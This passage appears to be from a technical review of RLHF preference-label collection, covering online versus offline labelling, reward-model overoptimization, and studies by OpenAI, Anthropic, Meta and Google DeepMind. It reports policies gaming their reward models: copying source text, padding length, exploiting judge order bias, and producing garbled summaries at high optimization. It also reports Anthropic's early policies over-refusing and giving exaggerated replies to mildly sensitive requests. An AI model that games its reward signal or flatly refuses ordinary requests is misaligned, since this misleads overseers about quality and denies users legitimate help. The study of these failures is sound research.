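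The team collected the offline labels through the same hurried process because it had expected to need online collection for everything. This makes the comparison between online and offline fairer, but neither policy shows what results more careful labeling would have produced.

The software was also hard to build and repair. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training depended on each other, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep, so this continued until the run finished. They suggest letting any rater stop training.

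For future work they recommended collecting labels in batches between rounds of policy training, as in iterated RLHF. The responses in each batch are slightly out of date by the time the reward model is trained on them, but researchers have time to check the labels first.

### Larger batches and better-trained raters

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tried this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, training models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They sent raters large batches of comparisons and, between batches, retrained on all the labels collected so far. They call this "offline", but the later batches included summaries from newer policies, so it was a loose form of iterated RLHF. Anthropic later did this kind of relabelling regularly.

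The researchers also changed how they worked with raters. New raters received paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether raters' standards drifted, most batches also included comparisons between human summaries and those of a fixed model, and the results stayed roughly constant.

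On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Raters chose between only two summaries, so chance agreement was 50% and these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. The results on copying are more informative. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human summary 97% of the time. In 2020, on a filtered version of the same dataset, simple copying did poorly in human evaluations. The filtering had removed many weak human summaries, which may explain part of the reversal.

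The new raters still preferred a news article's first three sentences to the human summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where this preference was especially strong and judged the raters' choices reasonable overall. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of the cases and included information that was not in the article in 10. Some of what had looked like a bad habit in 2019 may therefore have been a fair response to poor reference summaries.

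The new policies did not learn to copy the Reddit posts. Measured by shared word pairs, the larger model's summaries overlapped with the posts by 46%, compared with 49% before preference training. But this model had first learned to imitate human summaries, and the 2019 policy that started the same way had also copied little. Better raters probably helped, but the starting point could explain much of the difference.

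Labels on the current policy's responses may be more relevant, but each one is less reliable when the two responses are very similar. The best raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when comparing a human summary with one from a model trained only to imitate. The weakest raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same preference-trained policy, and the researchers agreed with each other no more often on those comparisons.

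### What raters saw as optimisation increased

Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimization with human raters two years before Gao, Schulman and Hilton simulated it. They trained several policies against the third of their four generations of reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

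One policy trained to a KL distance of 250 began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Stiennon and colleagues stopped training the policies they finally used at distances of 18 and 14.

This collapse came from reward-model error, which new labels should be able to correct. The fourth reward model added about 17,600 labels to the third's 47,100. About 15,000 of the new labels involved at least one summary from a system optimised against the third reward model, but none of those summaries came from the policy at a distance of 250.

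Stiennon and colleagues did not isolate the effect of these labels. Their fourth reward model had over a third more data than the one before it, as well as cleaner data and better training settings. They also did not train a version on the same number of labels collected only on the starting model's summaries. Their work shows that careful relabelling in batches can produce a good summariser, but Ziegler and colleagues' noisier comparison is better evidence on whether fresh labels help.

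Summary length involved both kinds of error. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper's figure varies by section), while people preferred it 76% of the time. That gap is reward-model error, and more labels on such pairs could narrow it.

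But the raters also tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI reported that the policies learned to write up to the maximum length, and that adjusting for length cut the larger model's win rate against human summaries from 70% to 65%. The raters' preference was label error if readers wanted shorter summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues call the choice of how much detail to include arbitrary.

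## Regular relabelling at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic retrained about once a week on new human comparisons. The researchers then compared training on the new data with training on the same amount of old data. OpenAI's second summarisation project had also collected labels in batches, but without this test. In 2023, Meta ran a cycle similar to Anthropic's for its Llama 2 models, with almost nine times as many labels, but it didn't run the test either.

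### How the weekly cycle worked

Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models about any task that needed only text. At each turn a worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For a separate dataset on harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

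The models that generated the responses changed during the project. At first the workers talked to a context-distilled model, a language model trained to answer as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Once the researchers had enough labels to train a reward model, they used it for best-of-n sampling, so each response a worker saw was the highest-scoring of several, usually 16, from the same context-distilled model. In a final phase of about five weeks, the responses came from policies trained with RLHF.

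In each round of that phase, the researchers trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its responses, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models on the combined data and new policies against those reward models. They trained the final reward model on all three sets of comparisons, but it was less accurate on the newer ones.

| Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
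|---|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The same model with best-of-n sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Bai and colleagues call this "online" training but note that their use of the word is unusual. In each round, they trained the reward model and the policy from scratch, restarting the policy from the context-distilled model rather than continuing to update the previous one. A new policy therefore couldn't inherit bad behaviour directly from last week's policy, but it could relearn that behaviour if the new reward model still scored it highly.

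RLHF also makes a policy's responses more alike, so workers have less to choose between. Ziegler and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in 2019, when nearly every summary was a copy of the source. Anthropic partly addressed the problem by deploying several policies to workers at once, taken from different rounds and from different points within a training run. This also let the researchers compare their models throughout the process.

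### Why high scores were the weak point

A reward model is well calibrated if workers choose responses as often as its scores imply. For example, they should choose a response that scores 1 point higher than the alternative 73% of the time. On ordinary held-out comparisons, Anthropic's reward models were well calibrated when trained on helpfulness alone and slightly underconfident when trained on both datasets.

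The reward models' accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. Labelling more high-quality responses can fix only the shortage of examples. But that shortage matters a lot in RLHF, because a policy trained to get high scores will mostly write the kind of response that is rarest in the reward model's training data.

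The KL penalty offered little protection here. The researchers gave it a weight of 0.001, and the policy's KL distance usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 points off the reward. They say it might have been unnecessary. Because the penalty was so small, the reward model had to stay accurate as the policy changed.

To see when the reward model stopped being accurate, the researchers split the comparisons from the first two rows of the table into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the data. Larger reward models were less prone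 to this problem.

This test needs no new labels, but it can't detect an error that both halves share. Both reward models were trained on judgments from the same pool of workers, about responses from the same language model. If neither half contained long, confident and wrong answers, both reward models could overrate such answers and still give similar scores. Bai and colleagues therefore say that the test is not conclusive.

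One of Anthropic's evaluation questions illustrates such an error. A user asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation with several mistakes, such as putting the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. The researchers wrote both responses, and they suggest that the reward models failed because they had trained only on text written by models. The labels may also have contributed, since workers weren't expected to check facts and often preferred responses with broken web links.

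### Old and new data at equal size

Workers clearly preferred the policies trained on all the data, including the weekly batches, to policies trained without those batches. The comparison wasn't fair, though, because the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. For example, PPO reused each sample four times instead of once, and the reward model's input could include twice as much of the conversation.

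The extra data alone would probably have made little difference. For reward models trained on the helpfulness comparisons from before the weekly cycle, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula that relates accuracy to the size of the model and of the dataset. For a reward model of fixed size, it implies that going from $D_1$ comparisons to $D_2$ changes accuracy by about:

$$0.015 \log\left(\frac{D_2}{D_1}\right)$$

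Twenty percent more comparisons of the same kind would therefore raise accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The changes in settings were harder to rule out.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One learned from a reward model trained on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons collected with the context-distilled model, and the other from a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each row of the table. The total number of comparisons and all the training settings were the same, and both policies trained only for helpfulness.

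Workers then held conversations in which each policy wrote one response per turn, and the researchers converted the workers' choices between responses to Elo scores. A policy that leads by 100 Elo points wins 64% of comparisons, and one that leads by 174 points wins 73%, which is equivalent to a 1-point lead on the reward model's scale. Bai and colleagues plot both policies' scores over the course of training but don't list the values, and write that the policy trained on the mixture is "clearly preferred".

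The datasets were the same size, so the number of labels doesn't explain the result. The policy trained on the mixture did better even though the researchers had removed about 29,000 of the older comparisons to make room for newer ones. As in Graff and colleagues' search for molecules, which examples the researchers labelled mattered as well as how many.

The experiment doesn't show that the weekly labels caused the improvement. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. Another third came from best-of-n sampling, which also produced better responses than those in the original dataset. A policy trained on 44,000 comparisons from the first two rows might have done just as well, but Anthropic didn't train one. The researchers were optimistic that data from RLHF policies would be more useful than best-of-n data in the long run, because the final reward model was less accurate on it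 (67% against 70%). But a pair can be hard to predict either because it contains something new to learn or because the two responses are about equally good.

The workers and the prompts changed along with the responses. Bai and colleagues warn that the pool of workers changed and probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more reliable regardless of which model wrote the responses. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, plus others written by a language model, so the policy for the mixture trained on prompts from later conversations too. These differences could be small, but the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of fresh responses.

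### Errors that the new labels left in place

Although the final reward model was trained on every weekly batch, it still overestimated how much workers would like the policy. As training went on, its scores implied a larger rise in Elo than the workers' choices did.

Some of this gap came from the way the researchers measured it. During training, the policy wrote only the final response in a conversation that other models had conducted, whereas in the workers' tests, the policies being compared had also written all of the assistant's earlier turns. When the researchers used the reward model to score the workers' actual conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Another possible cause is that preferences aren't always additive. If a reward model correctly scores one response 2 points above a second, and the second 2 points above a third, workers may still prefer the first to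 the third less often than a 4-point lead predicts. The rest of the gap was ordinary reward-model error.

Earlier in the project, many policies gave exaggerated replies to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the instruction to pick the more harmful response when collecting harmlessness data. Each conversation continued from that response, so beyond the first turn the data contained no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and a policy could score very well by flatly refusing.

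Collecting more labels under that instruction would have added more examples of what to avoid, even with responses from the latest policy. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, and planned to ask workers to choose the best response in future. The search in the engineering example also missed the best design until someone chose to test in a different place.

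The Elo scores are also weak evidence about label error, because workers from the same pool labelled the training data and judged the resulting models. If workers liked responses with invented links, a policy that produced more such responses would have gained Elo points. Anthropic had chosen its main workers for the quality of their writing and didn't screen them for agreement with the researchers. When it checked later, workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 project (chance is 50% in both).

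### Meta's fourteen batches

Meta's programme was much larger. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, the last had 249,356, and the final three made up 45% of the total. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much. They judged helpfulness and safety separately, and Meta trained a reward model for each.

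Touvron and colleagues gathered new labels on the latest model before each new round of tuning. Like Anthropic, they reasoned that a policy's responses change as it improves, and that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it has not trained on the new kind of response. They cite a 2020 study as evidence, but did not test the effect of keeping an old reward model.

Before Meta had enough preference labels of its own, it trained Llama 2's reward models on public preference datasets, whose responses came from other models or from people on sites such as StackExchange. It later kept some of this data in the training mix because the data did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

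The researchers held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to measure reward-model accuracy, which rose as the weekly data accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. The final helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of the helpfulness labels, and the final safety model predicted 64.5% of the safety labels. Accuracy was higher when annotators had called one response "significantly better", at 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety. It was about 55% for both when annotators were unsure or saw a negligible difference.

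Each week's reward model had more data as well as newer data, so a rise in accuracy over time doesn't show that the labels had to be fresh. A fall in accuracy on the latest batch would be just as ambiguous, because annotators called a growing share of pairs nearly equal as the policies improved, which would have made later batches harder for any reward model. The decline from 74% to 67% across Anthropic's three datasets may have the same cause.

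A more informative test, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in production, compares old and new reward models on the same batches. Each time the developers added a batch of preference data to the training set, the new reward model did better on that batch, but its accuracy on earlier batches changed little. If the improvement had come only from having more labels, accuracy should have risen on the earlier batches too. The developers conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. This supports Meta's reason for collecting new labels, although batches can also differ in their prompts and raters, not only in the policy that wrote the responses.

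### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, V1 to V5, and compared them with ChatGPT. When scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Because these reward models might favour a policy trained to maximise their scores, Touvron and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's win rates were lower under GPT-4, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

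Llama 2-Chat's margin over ChatGPT was smallest among human raters, whose judgments the reward models were supposed to predict. On about 4,000 prompts, the raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. These figures aren't directly comparable with the automatic results, because the human test used different prompts and covered only helpfulness. It also left out coding and reasoning.

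Touvron and colleagues checked for overoptimization by also scoring their policies with a more general reward model trained on public data. If the policies had been exploiting flaws in Meta's own reward models, the two sets of scores should have diverged. The researchers saw no such divergence and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped to prevent it.

That may be right, but Meta had other safeguards. It used a KL penalty and stopped PPO runs early based on held-out prompts. Until V4 it trained the policy without PPO, by sampling several responses to each prompt and training the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that best-of-n sampling keeps a policy much closer to its starting point than reinforcement learning does. The second reward model could also have shared some of the first one's flaws, such as a preference for length. The average response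 in Meta's comparisons grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, although harder prompts may have called for longer answers.

The versions themselves can't settle the question, because too much changed between them.

| What changed | How it changed over the programme |
|---|---|
| Number of labels | From 5,561 after the first batch to over 1.4 million |
| Annotators | Meta hired more of them, and they became more familiar with the work |
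| Prompts | Annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones and longer conversations |
| Training method | Imitating the highest-scoring samples until V4, with PPO added afterwards |
| Samples to imitate | Only those from the previous version up to V3, then the best from all earlier versions |
| Other training | After V3, a method for following instructions across a long conversation |
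| Safety testing | Experts attacked successive models, and Meta trained on what they found |

Any of these could have improved a later version. One of the changes was to bring back the best samples from all previous versions. V3 had learned only from V2's samples and was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. This problem went away after the change, though the researchers give no figures. The samples were responses for the policy to imitate rather than preference labels, but the lesson is similar to that of the engineer who kept only her latest measurements.

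Meta had enough data to compare early and late labels fairly. The first seven batches together contain 280,494 comparisons, slightly more than the last batch. The researchers could have trained one reward model on the last batch and another on an equal number of early labels, then trained a policy against each with the same prompts and settings. This would have controlled for the number of labels and the training method, but not for the difference in annotators.

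### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons in 2022 and urged other developers to share theirs, but few have. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Many teams new to RLHF use judgements from AI models or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human labels.

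Lambert also describes how developers buy human labels. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. Teams often discard much of the early data while they and the vendor work out the instructions, and hope the later batches will improve the model. Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, so a developer can't delay labelling until the next policy is ready. If training goes badly, raters go on comparing responses from a model that the team already doubts, so even newly collected labels can be out of date by the time the team uses them.

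Developers generally assume that the best preference data comes from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert shares this view but says that the need for such data "is not well documented". In support, he cites Malik and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025) and early reports on Claude and Llama 2, in which several stages of RLHF improved the final model. Meta's results by version, unlike Anthropic's 2022 experiment, did not match the number of labels, so the two programmes together are weaker support than they may appear.

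Labels on another model's responses can also work well. Anthropic collected nearly all its comparisons on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, yet the resulting reward models also improved policies less than a fiftieth of that size. Training these small policies was less stable, and Bai and colleagues think this is probably because small models write responses unlike those the reward models learned from. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' responses in its reward-model training and saw no harm from doing so.

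Lambert names Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 as recent open models that report broad gains from preference training with DPO. Tülu 3's gains from this training include mathematics, coding and following instructions. Lambert does not break these gains down by whose responses were in the data, so they are good evidence that preference training helps, but they don't show how much of the improvement depends on fresh labels.

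A new California law, AB 2013, might have supplied some of the missing facts about commercial models, since it requires developers to publish information about their training data. *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (Jones Day, 2025) lists examples of this information, including the data's sources, collection period and date of first use. Full disclosure would show how old a preference dataset is, but not necessarily which model wrote its responses.

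According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published statements under California's AB 2013 by 1 January 2026, in varying detail, while xAI sued the state's attorney general. The firm adds that the law itself sets no specific penalty for developers who don't comply. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted a short summary and Anthropic a more structured document, and that neither named the specific datasets it had used.

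Companies have, however, disclosed a few details. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI revealed that users' votes had contributed to the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* labels each reward model with the date of its latest batch, so RM_240923, for example, includes data up to 23 September 2024. But Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

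## Google DeepMind's controlled comparison of fixed and fresh samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), by Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared policies that learned from a fixed set of responses with policies that learned from their own responses, using the same original labels and the same loss for both. This comparison changed much less than Anthropic's matched experiment of 2022, which changed the responses, the prompts and the pool of workers at once. The policies that learned from their own responses did better. However, a model trained on the original labels judged those responses, so the experiment tested online sampling without fresh labelling.

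### Two uses of the same labels

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. For each dataset, they trained a judge with 11 billion parameters on the human labels. This gold judge stood in for the human raters, as the gold model did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's simulation, and relabelled every pair in the dataset.

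The offline policy trained directly on these gold-labelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers used the same pairs to train a smaller judge, the proxy. At each step, the online policy generated two responses to each prompt in a batch, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the labelled pair. The gold judge labelled none of these responses.

The two policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. Both policies started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate the winning and losing responses in all four datasets. Tang and colleagues trained the policies with IPO rather than PPO because PPO requires the policy's own samples and can't easily run on a fixed dataset. At the standard penalty weight of 0.1, IPO's target for every pair is to multiply the odds of the winning response over the losing one by e⁵, or about 148. A standard run had 4,000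 steps of 32 pairs, so the online policy trained on 128,000 pairs of its own responses.

The judges compared two responses at a time instead of scoring each one separately, and the order of the responses affected their choices. Randomising the order during training didn't fully remove this bias, and the researchers found that online training could easily exploit the remaining bias. They therefore had the judges compare each pair in both orders.

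### Win rate against KL distance

To measure quality, Tang and colleagues had the gold judge compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. They plotted each policy's win rate as a function of its KL distance from the starting model. The prompts came from the training data, so the results don't measure performance on new prompts.

On all four datasets, the online and offline policies both improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from the starting model, so online sampling didn't prevent overoptimization. But at the same KL distance the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rate was higher on every dataset. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues plot these results but don't list the values.

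The offline policies had the advantage of more tuning. The researchers used one set of hyperparameters for the online policies, but pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three penalty weights and two training lengths. They did not match the amount of computation, though. Online training also requires training a judge and generating new responses throughout the run, so a developer with little computing power might still do better with offline training.

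### The same data in a different order

One explanation for the gap is that the online policy trains on a wider range of responses, because it generates new ones throughout training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and used them as a fixed dataset for a new policy. When they kept the pairs in their original order, the new policy went through the same updates from the same starting point and performed about as well as the online one. The data had to match exactly, because losing even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

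They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but in random order. It did little better than policies trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where shuffled data gave nearly the same result as online training. Light shuffling made no clear difference on any dataset, so the responses don't have to come from the exact current version of the policy.

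The range of responses alone therefore can't explain the gap. Coverage may still matter in a broader sense, because it depends on which policy is learning. A policy trained on shuffled pairs develops differently from the one that wrote them, and it may come to favour responses that the other policy never tried, on which it gets no feedback. The researchers took the idea for this test from Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), who trained two agents on the same stream of data, generated by only one of them, and found that the passive agent struggled.

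### Data from a stronger policy

The offline policies might also have done worse because the responses in the original datasets weren't very good. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the online policy from the end of training to generate both responses to each prompt, and the gold judge labelled the pairs. A new policy trained offline on this dataset was only slightly better than the starting model, even though the responses it learned from had very high win rates.

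Training a policy with IPO on two excellent responses doesn't necessarily make it more likely to produce the better one. IPO depends only on the gap between them, and the policy can widen that gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further.

The researchers also mixed responses from different stages of online training, again with labels from the gold judge.

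| Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | How well the trained policy did |
|---|---|---|
| The original datasets' sources | Gold judge | The offline baseline |
| The current policy | Proxy judge | Better than the baseline at equal KL distance |
| The online policy at every stage, shuffled | Proxy judge | Little better than the baseline, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The starting model and the online policy after 800 steps | Gold judge | Similar to the baseline, varying by dataset |
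| The online policy after 800 and after 4,000 steps | Gold judge | Worse than with one response from the starting model |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, for both responses | Gold judge | Slightly better than the starting model |

Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or resembled its responses. A large quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that data close to the starting model let the policy make at least one solid improvement, as it would early in online training.

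The last three rows show that new labels aren't enough when most or all of the responses come from a policy other than the one being trained. The gold judge had just labelled those pairs, and its labels were correct by definition. Anthropic's smaller policies did benefit from labels on a larger model's responses, but they were trained with a reward model that scored their own responses.

### Judging pairs and writing responses

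A policy trained with IPO can also be used as a judge, because its probabilities imply a reward for each response. On the original pairs, offline policies agreed with the gold judge at most about 70% of the time, while the proxy judges agreed with it between 70% and 90% of the time. The online policies might therefore have done better because they learned from a more accurate judge.

But among the offline policies, Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy in judging the original pairs and win rate. The online policies wrote the best responses, yet their accuracy on those pairs stayed slightly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

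Part of the reason is that a policy can learn to rank two responses correctly without becoming more likely to write the better one. Suppose the starting model gives each response in a pair a probability of 1%, and training lowers the winner to 0.5% and the loser to 0.1%. The policy now favours the winner by 5 to 1, but it has also moved 1.4% of its probability to other responses, whose quality the comparison didn't measure. In all the experiments, the original winning responses became less likely during training, and their probability fell most steeply offline. Online, the policy keeps getting feedback on the responses it has become more likely to write, so training can correct it if those responses are bad.

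To check whether the loss was responsible, the researchers tried one that trains the policy to imitate the winning response and ignores the losing one. The online policies still did better on two datasets. On Chatbot Arena there was little difference, with offline training slightly ahead at larger KL distances. Shuffled data from an online run now worked about as well as online training, so with this loss the range of responses could explain the gap between online and offline training. The damage from shuffling seems to depend on also lowering the probability of losing responses.

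Larger policies narrowed the gap between offline and online training but did not close it. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters using the same proxy judge. On two of three tasks, policies trained on shuffled data came much closer to matching online training as they grew. Policies trained on the original dataset also improved relative to online training, but more slowly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the gap would eventually disappear.

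### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in offline training, even though there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier project. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. SLiC is a loss that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

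As KL distance grew, win rates rose and then fell. Policies with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and got worse as they trained on the rest. They made only one pass through the dataset, so the decline didn't come from repeating the same examples. The smallest models moved furthest from their starting point and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to overoptimization, with little or none in the largest model.

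Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to standard RLHF also described these offline results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the earlier work, $R$ was the gain in reward over the starting model, but Rafailov and colleagues used the win rate instead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results. For positive constants, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, so the whole gain is lost once the KL distance reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that performance rises and then falls than they are for this exact formula.

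Among models of the same size, a policy's accuracy at judging pairs predicted little about how well it wrote, as in Google DeepMind's experiment. The researchers also could not prevent overoptimization by penalising length, although length is one of the features that these policies exploit.

In a toy experiment, the researchers built a tree of possible paths, trained a small network on three of them, and then gave it a single comparison between two. With each of the three losses, the network ended up giving substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. This is the same coverage problem as in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' example with three responses.

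Rafailov and colleagues didn't train any policies online, so their results can't show whether new samples or labels would have helped. They also trained on human labels but evaluated with GPT-4, so some of the decline could be due to differences between GPT-4's judgments and the raters' preferences. Such differences can't explain the decline in Google DeepMind's experiment, because the gold judge provided both the labels and the final evaluations.

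### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Both of these 2024 papers used models that are now old and very small, but the main result has held up on newer ones. *Humanline* (2025) reports a consensus in recent work that online training can reach higher performance but requires more computing and is less stable.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) replicated the comparison with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using DPO with the same settings and number of updates for offline and online training. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original human comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. Online training did better across three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge. Picking the best and worst of 25 also makes the two summaries in a pair more different, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

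Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues helps show when new samples are useful. The starting model wrote every summary in the original dataset, and GPT-4o labelled them. Training on new samples from the starting model, labelled by a reward model, worked about as well as ordinary offline DPO. But when they sampled from the policy that offline DPO had produced and trained it on those new pairs, it improved further, without any new labels from GPT-4o.

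Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that online training does better because it samples from the current policy. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained on the old labels can't add any information about preferences, however new the responses are. They suggest that the reward model helps because recognising a good summary is easier to learn than writing one.

The gap between offline and online training was wide with a larger and more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In experiments at Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*) varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated the responses, and used the same frozen reward model to choose the winners throughout. The starting model had a win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that adjusts for response length, with GPT-4o as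 the judge. Offline DPO raised this to 39.4% and online DPO to 62.8%. Updating the copy every ten steps gave 61.1%, which fits the earlier finding that light shuffling did little harm. The policies trained online also generated increasingly long responses, because the reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores.

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on maths problems, where a program checked every new answer against the known solution. The online policy therefore did get fresh labels, though they marked each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing answers. Accuracy on a set of test problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.7% with online DPO. The experiment can't separate the effect of the new answers from the effect of checking them.

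Work from 2026 mostly tests how old the samples can be. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method that reuses earlier samples matches or beats group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common online method, on competition maths and coding. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that old samples can destabilise GRPO because a few of them dominate the updates. With a correction, training stayed stable even with samples 128 steps out of date. These results weaken the case for sampling from the exact current policy, but they don't show that a dataset fixed before training is just as good.

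A fixed dataset can still be a sensible choice if it comes from the model about to be trained. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to avoid the cost of online training for AI research agents. Its 21,000 pairs come from the starting model's attempts at each task, the kind of fixed data that worked well in Google DeepMind's tests.

A recent comparison in a narrower setting also favours online training. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that offline DPO with a weak KL penalty often broke the required output format, while GRPO penalised each formatting mistake as soon as the policy made it. The two methods use different losses, so the comparison doesn't show that the fixed data alone caused the failure.

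### Where fresh labels might have helped

As the online policies in Google DeepMind's experiment trained, the proxy judge agreed with the gold judge less and less often. Tang and colleagues measured agreement at ten points in a run, using 64 pairs from around each point. The proxy was trained on the original pairs, and the policy's responses were becoming less like the ones in those pairs. The researchers say this could partly explain why the online policies overoptimized, although later pairs may also have been harder to judge.

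Gold labels on those later responses could have shown where the proxy was wrong, but the researchers never retrained the proxy on such labels. The online policies therefore did better by making better use of labels that the offline policies also had. The comparison doesn't measure how much more a developer could gain by paying for new labels.

One policy in the experiment, the fixed opponent in the win-rate tests, did learn from fresh labels. Tang and colleagues trained it online with the gold judge instead of the proxy, so at the standard settings it would have received gold labels on 128,000 pairs of its own responses. They treat its performance as the best available. But the other policies' win rates against it don't measure the value of fresh labels either, because the researchers didn't match the number of gold labels. The opponent also had an advantage because it trained on labels from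 the same judge that decided the final comparisons.

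## Why coverage matters, and what caution can do without new labels

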